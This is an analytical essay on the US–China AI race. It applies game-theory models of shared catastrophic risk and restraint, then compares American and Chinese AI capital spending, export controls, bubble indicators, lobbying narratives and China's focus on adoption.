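The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for internal controls, an internal team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan's model suggests that this could reduce the danger without slowing any lab. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would bring the chance down to 4%. Writing the four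 measures into law would make them binding without limiting the labs' speed.

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs adopted the rule's pace, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A rule covering only American labs would have a similar weakness if Chinese labs were close behind.

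### The suicide region

In the contest with a shared danger, each country slows a little because its own spending adds to the risk. Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that even this restraint disappears near the end of a race to artificial general intelligence.

In his game the first country to deploy takes the prize, and if the AI turns out to be unsafe, both countries suffer equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 50, deploying costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each country would lose 500 in a catastrophe. The leader expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −70. The follower wins nothing, bears the same risk and expects −100. Leading is better by 30, and would be even if each country lost 5,000 in a catastrophe, because the expected loss is the same for the leader and the follower.

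Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which countries deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. With these numbers, a country would rather lead than follow once the prize is worth 12.5, but it expects to gain from deploying only above 137.5. A worse catastrophe raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region widens.

The problem gets worse when a country believes it is more cautious than its rival. If it thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first seems to cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, a reduction worth 50. It would then deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, and the more it feared catastrophe, the more eager it would be to deploy.

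Tan suggests two remedies. One is to make the deploying country forfeit a deposit if it skips independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to eliminate the region. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to be guaranteed about 48% of the prize, which is hard to reconcile with a race for dominance.

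### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Tan compares leading with following, but a country might also expect its rival to hold back. The table adds that possibility to the example and lists the US payoff first. If neither country deploys, nothing happens, and if both try to, each is equally likely to deploy first.

| | China holds | China deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds** | 0, 0 | −100, −70 |
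| **US deploys** | −70, −100 | −85, −85 |

The United States does better to hold if China holds, and to try to beat China if China deploys. Both holding and both deploying are therefore equilibria, which makes this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The same is true throughout the suicide region, where leading is worse than both holding but better than following. Tan reaches his bleak conclusion by taking the rival's acceleration as given, because he argues that the race is already under way.

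*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, analyzes when mutual restraint is stable. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe costs D, building alone is a bad bet once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times worse and 1% if it is 99 times worse. The essay responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks the two stakes are equal. One reader objected that a leader who hopes advanced AI will abolish aging might value winning very highly.

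The severity of losing does not affect this threshold, because nobody loses if nobody builds, but it does affect how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back. In an invented case, winning is worth 10, catastrophe is worth −90, and catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening if anyone builds. If losing is worth −10, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 56% likely to build. If losing is worth −100, that limit falls to 19%. Two governments that agree about the danger could therefore still race because one of them fears losing more.

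*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes restraint differently, with both countries still developing the technology but more slowly and safely, so one of them still wins. Whether restraint is stable therefore depends partly on the gap between first and second place. Let A be the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, and x the chance that a careful country beats a hasty one. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than the shared cost of haste, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.25 for x, a shared cost above 20 makes restraint stable.

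Racing remains an equilibrium however large that loss is, because one hasty country is enough to cause all of it. Roussel and colleagues avoid this result by making the danger depend on how careful the winner was. A country that pauses can still win, and if it does, it wins safely. In their main case, the winner of a race faces a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race and gives the loss from catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning.

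| Rivals | Both race if the cost is below | In between | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 1.6 | Both racing and both pausing are stable | 8.9 |
| One has an 87.5% chance | 1.5 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 3.5 |

The second row uses the leader's chance of winning when it has seven times the laggard's compute and m is 1. A clear leader gains little by rushing, so the laggard is the obstacle to a pause. Pausing is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage. If the loser of an equal race keeps 30% of the prize's value, pausing can be stable once the cost reaches 0.8.

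These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks a catastrophe could mean extinction, so each state has a stronger self-interested case for a moratorium than the usual talk of an arms race suggests. But this case assumes that a state that pauses might still win, which seems reasonable for a leader with a long head start and doubtful for a state that is behind. If pausing meant certain defeat, a state facing a racing rival would bear the same risk whether or not it raced, and Tan's cancellation would apply again.

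Fear of defeat and fear of catastrophe may also rise together. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that an AI strong enough to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. A nuclear-armed rival would also have a reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished. Anyone who argues for racing because defeat would be ruinous therefore has to accept that racing could be too.

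### When only one side believes in the danger

These results mostly assume that both governments see the same danger and know that the other sees it. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation requires this common knowledge and ways to verify what the other side is doing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, and suggests that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

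When two sides disagree about a shared danger, the risk of catastrophe can rise. Let P be 100 and h be 0.01 again, but suppose only the United States believes in the danger. It acts as if a unit of guns costs 2, while China acts as if it costs 1. The United States spends 11.1 and China spends 22.2, so the chance of catastrophe is 33%, compared with 25% when both believe in the danger. If no catastrophe happens, China wins two times out of three. After allowing for the risk, China can expect 22.2 and the United States only 11.1, even though the United States is right about the danger.

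Each country also has a reason to distrust the other's warnings. A country that knew there was no danger could raise its expected payoff from 25 to 44.4 by convincing its rival that there was. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but according to the 2026 essay on the prisoner's dilemma, it is hard for an outsider to know what to make of this. Test results that both governments could reproduce would be more convincing than speeches.

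## What the spending record shows

Companies buy most compute, so the best evidence on national spending comes from their accounts. Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. These totals include spending on things other than AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. The totals also leave out some commitments for future compute, such as Google's $152 billion of signed leases and other obligations that have not yet begun.

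*Examining China’s AI Financing*, a September report from the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates data center investment in the United States at about $800 billion in 2026 and AI capital spending by Chinese companies at 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), twice the 2025 level. The credit rating agency Moody's reached nearly the same totals, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

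The most useful source on installed compute is an October estimate by Epoch AI, which the journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. According to the estimate, the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% of what came into use in the first half of 2026.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data center investment, 2026 (Rhodium Group) | about $800 billion | $139 billion |
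| Capital spending by the biggest technology companies, 2026 (Crowdfund Insider) | over $785 billion | about $140 billion |
| The same, forecast for 2027 | close to $1 trillion | $165 billion |
| Share of world AI compute (何) | 72% | about 10% |

These shares give the United States about seven times China's compute, the same ratio Dan Wang reported. China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI relies mainly on customs records, because Taiwanese plants package almost all advanced AI chips. Chips that China makes and packages at home would not appear in those records, so its estimate of China's share could be somewhat too low.

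Military AI budgets are tiny compared with data center investment. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Even ten times the 2024 request would be about 2% of American data center investment in 2026. The research firm Trivium China (2026) discusses a Chinese plan for a national network of data centers that would cost 2 trillion yuan over five years, or about $60 billion a year. Officials described that figure as the total investment the project would bring about, so much of it may be company money that the other estimates already count.

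### The richer country spends the larger share

Contest models predict that the poorer rival will devote a larger share of its resources to guns, but the United States devotes a larger share of its GDP to compute than China does. It spends nearly six times as much as China, and its economy is far less than six times the size of China's. If China's economy were two thirds the size of the American economy, for illustration, the American share would be almost four times the Chinese share. Adding all $60 billion a year of the data center plan to China's total would still leave the United States spending four times as much.

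Rhodium Group expects AI to make up only 1.5% to 2% of China's total investment by 2027, according to 虎嗅's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026). Investment is only one part of GDP, so AI's share of GDP would be lower still. Epoch AI's worldwide figure of nearly $1 trillion a year is roughly 1% of world GDP.

The gap has narrowed, though. American data center investment was about ten times China's in 2025, according to Rhodium Group estimates cited by BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. It is unclear whether the gap will keep narrowing, but Moody's forecasts for 2027 imply a ratio of about six to one. Rhodium Group expects China to spend $193 billion that year, which would bring the ratio closer to five to one.

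### Why the outlays are unequal

If both countries value the prize equally, the fixed-prize model predicts that they will spend the same amount of money, even if one pays far more for each unit of compute. In fact, one spends nearly six times as much as the other. The simplest repair is to let the countries value the prize differently. Under the ratio form, a country that values the prize six times as highly spends six times as much, whatever the value of m. But without independent evidence that the valuations differ, this only restates the spending gap as a gap in how much each country wants to win.

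Different civilian returns could also produce the gap. If the two countries value the prize equally, the model predicts that they spend equal amounts after subtracting civilian returns. If b, the civilian return per dollar spent, were 0.9 in the United States and 0.42 in China, the United States would spend nearly six times as much as China even if both valued the prize equally.

Revenue from AI models explains some of the gap between American and Chinese spending, but not all of it. Chinese models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, against $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, according to 虎嗅. If that revenue continued for five years and cost nothing to earn, b would be about 0.66 in the United States and 0.38 in China, and equal prizes would make American spending only 1.8 times as high as Chinese spending. This estimate excludes sales growth and revenue from advertising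 and renting out computers.

Low revenue in China partly reflects low prices. A standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the top Claude model. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan a day. Its users may still benefit a great deal, so b could be much higher for China as a country than for the companies that decide how much to build.

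Export controls strengthen the effect of civilian returns. Suppose a unit of compute costs 1 in the United States and 2 in China, and its civilian return is 0.9 in both. The net cost per unit is then 0.1 for the United States and 1.1 for China. With equal prizes, the United States would spend 5.5 times as much money as China, close to the actual ratio, but it would also have 11 times the compute, more than the estimates show.

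The controls both raise the price of chips and limit how many Chinese companies can get. According to Rhodium Group, Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because the company had trouble obtaining AI chips. When supply improved, Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 527% more than a year before (郑 2026, *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*). Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told analysts in November that changes in compute policy around the world may lead the company to lower its long-term building targets (饶 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). A company that cannot get chips spends less than it wants to, so its spending does not measure how much it values winning.

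Chinese companies also have less access to money. Chinese AI startups raised about $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The two figures come from datasets that use different methods. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group report, expects financing to matter more than chips in the long run (ChinaTechNews, *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*, 2026).

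China puts less than 2% of its investment into AI, so it is not short of money overall, and Beijing could direct more to the AI labs if it wanted to. Rhodium Group expects state money to keep going mainly to chips, which suggests that Beijing either sees chips as the tighter limit or puts a lower value on having the best models.

### Whether each side reacts to the other

In the fixed-prize model, a leader spends more when the laggard catches up, but a laggard spends less when the leader pulls further ahead.

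The last two years do not fit this. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (JPMorganChase, 2026) estimates that American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, and Moody's puts Chinese spending that year at $65 billion. If m is 1 and all of this money counts as guns, China was making its best reply only if it valued the prize at about $630 billion a year. At that valuation, China's best reply would have been to spend nothing once American spending reached $800 billion. China instead doubled its spending, which fits the model only if its valuation had risen to about $1.1 trillion a year. A simpler explanation is that companies in both countries spent more because they saw better models and fast-growing use at the same time.

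Shorter-run changes in spending seem to follow supply more than the rival's budget. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. Tencent's spending rose and fell with its access to chips. Alibaba attributed part of its higher spending to higher prices for chip components, and that part bought no extra compute.

Research on past arms races draws on much longer records. Alekseev and Lin's estimate of m, for example, rests on 72 years of Western and Eastern bloc military budgets. Even over that span, it is hard to tell whether the blocs were reacting to each other's spending or to a common cause, such as a crisis that alarmed both. The AI boom has produced about three annual observations, and spending rose in all of them, so the same method could not yet distinguish rivalry from shared optimism about AI.

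### Reading the prize from the spending

Solving the fixed-prize model for P gives the prize that would justify a given level of spending. For equal rivals, P = 4(1 − b)G/m. In the earlier hypothetical case, where each side spends $500 billion a year and m is 1, the implied prize is $2 trillion if b is 0 and $400 billion if b is 0.8.

When spending is unequal, the formula becomes P = (1 − b)G/(m × p(1 − p)), where p is the country's chance of winning. The table applies this formula to Rhodium Group's totals of $800 billion and $139 billion, assuming a dollar buys the same amount of compute in both countries.

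| Decisiveness, m | Civilian return, b | Prize to the United States, per year | Prize to China, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $6.3 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 1 | 0.8 | $1.3 trillion | $220 billion |
| 1 | 0.95 | $320 billion | $55 billion |
| 0.5 | 0 | $7.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | $1.5 trillion | $270 billion |

The implied prize depends far more on b than on m. Halving m raises it by about a fifth, while raising b from 0 to 0.95 cuts it by 95%. It falls to zero if the last dollar of compute fully pays for itself.

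The size of the prize depends even more on which spending counts as guns, as it did in Alekseev and Lin's estimate of the military prize. If only the Pentagon's $1.8 billion request counts, and an equal rival spends the same, the prize with m = 1 is about $7 billion a year. The same spending record is therefore consistent with a prize of $7 billion or $7.7 trillion.

The calculation has other weaknesses. It treats a year's purchases as a year's cost, although Google expects its servers to last six years. It also treats the separate decisions of dozens of companies as a single national decision. Like Alekseev and Lin's method, it cannot show that either side is overinvesting.

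### Customers or a bubble

Commercial demand might explain the whole build-up without any national prize. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who tracks mentions of superintelligence, found none in Amazon's or Google's latest results. Alibaba's revenue from AI and cloud computing rose 53% in a year, and Wu expects its AI investments to pay for themselves within three years, according to 饶. Baidu's managers said they would invest where demand is clear and not blindly chase foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on (DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*).

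Executives have reason to describe spending to investors in commercial terms, whatever else motivates it. The revenue figures are stronger evidence of a commercial motive, and companies with growing sales would be expanding their data centers even without competition from China.

The case for a bubble rests on how far spending has run ahead of income. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion for the four American companies that Fitzgerald follows. Rhodium Group finds that five American companies raised $163 billion in net new debt in the first half of 2026, up from $90 billion in all of 2025. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, also describes "shadow borrowing", in which investors lend money to build a data center and the technology company rents it for years, so most of the debt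 stays off the company's books.

China shows some of the same signs. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and a shortfall of 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors have valued DeepSeek at about 163 times its annual revenue, according to Huxiu (虎嗅).

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. They consider the large public suppliers better supported than privately held model developers or speculative data center projects. Their main evidence for real demand includes Nvidia's data center revenue, which reached $75.2 billion in a single quarter, but much of that revenue is the capital spending whose soundness is in question. Revenue from people and businesses that use AI is better evidence.

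A bubble would also explain why the United States outspends China by so much, since American investors have been more willing to pay for distant profits. Rungcharoenkitkul's estimate that companies invest well above the efficient level also doesn't depend on competition with a foreign rival. According to a commentary that Caixin Global summarizes, the American stock market's exuberance helps by offsetting the underinvestment that spillovers would otherwise cause. On this view, China has the investment problem, because its stock market is less exuberant and its government has to make up the shortfall.

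### Who gains from the race story

Companies that want fewer rules, more public money or faster permits have a reason to describe AI as a race with China. Transformer traces this argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned senators that restrictions could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of proposals that include looser copyright rules.

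Nvidia and Anthropic both start from competition with China but support opposite policies. Nvidia argues that the United States wins by selling its chips widely, including to China, while Anthropic argues that it wins by withholding them from China. Each position suits the company's own business, but that does not make either one wrong. Some people who warn about China were worried about it before they had a commercial interest in the issue.

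Self-interest explains companies' talk of a race better than it explains their spending. A company can gain from persuading Washington that there is a race, but gains nothing from believing its own exaggeration and spending an extra $100 billion. Direct public money is also too small to account for an $800 billion build-up. Race talk could matter more by easing the limits on power and land that slow construction, and by leading each government to expect the worst of the other. Liu and Widder describe how such talk could reinforce itself, as people cite the results of the spending as proof of the race.

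### China's bet on adoption

If China is competing mainly to put AI to use, comparing US and Chinese spending on frontier compute measures only the contest the US is in. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in industries such as manufacturing and healthcare, and are not aiming for AGI. China's "AI Plus" program does not mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the government has not tried to bring the country's compute under central control, as a national AGI project would probably require. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin calls the competition a platform race, in which the country whose tools the rest of the world adopts does best, and argues that several countries can gain at once.

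In the models' terms, China would then have a smaller prize for frontier compute and a larger one for adoption. Its guns would include things that the spending totals leave out, such as factory robots. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, China had about 2 million of these in operation in 2024, five times as many as the United States.

It is unclear whether China is ahead in adoption, and the three surveys CSIS compares disagree. In 2024, 83% of Chinese organizations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. A 2025 survey found business use almost equal, at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. Microsoft estimated later that year that 15% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26% in the United States. China's lead is clearer in robots than in software.

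The focus on adoption may also be a response to scarcity. Chan attributes it partly to limited compute and capital, and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Spending was modest in 2025 but doubled the next year when the supply of chips improved, which suggests that the earlier level was not entirely a choice.

That doubling is still compatible with an adoption strategy, because serving users also takes chips. China's daily consumption of tokens, the fragments of text that models process and generate, grew from 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to 虎嗅. A country could use most of its new chips to answer users' questions and still fall further behind in training the largest models.

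### What would tell the explanations apart

A sharp fall in share prices or a rise in borrowing costs would best reveal what is driving the build-up. If it is a bubble, companies would quickly cancel projects, including ones with customers waiting. If commercial demand is driving it, companies with full data centers would keep building from their own income. If national rivalry matters a great deal, governments would replace the lost private money, and the amount they were willing to spend would measure P better than anything in the present record.

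Companies' own forecasts offer a slower test of the commercial explanation. Amazon expects growth above 40% in its cloud business for two years, and Alibaba expects its cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. Meeting these targets without large discounts would make that explanation much stronger. Revenue from AI labs is weaker evidence when the labs are spending money that their suppliers invested in them.

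The American rule on renting chips, in force since November, is a natural experiment, but probably too weak to show an effect on spending. In the fixed-prize example, doubling the rival's cost cut both countries' spending by 11%. If rivalry accounted for a tenth of American spending, an 11% cut to that tenth would lower the total by about 1%, too little to detect in a year when companies expect to spend at least a quarter more.

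For China, the useful evidence is how companies use additional chips. If labs put them into much larger training runs, scarcity was holding them back from the frontier. The preference for adoption is real if labs mostly use the chips to serve more users. Power use at the largest sites could help outsiders tell which is happening, since a big training run needs many chips in one place. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes an Epoch AI tally in which China currently has only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centers, including those under construction.

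Comparing the dates of many warnings about an AI race with China to the dates of Chinese model releases and of bills would help to separate worry from lobbying. Worry should prompt warnings when Chinese models improve, and lobbying should prompt them when a bill is moving. For example, campaigners against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would help China take the lead.
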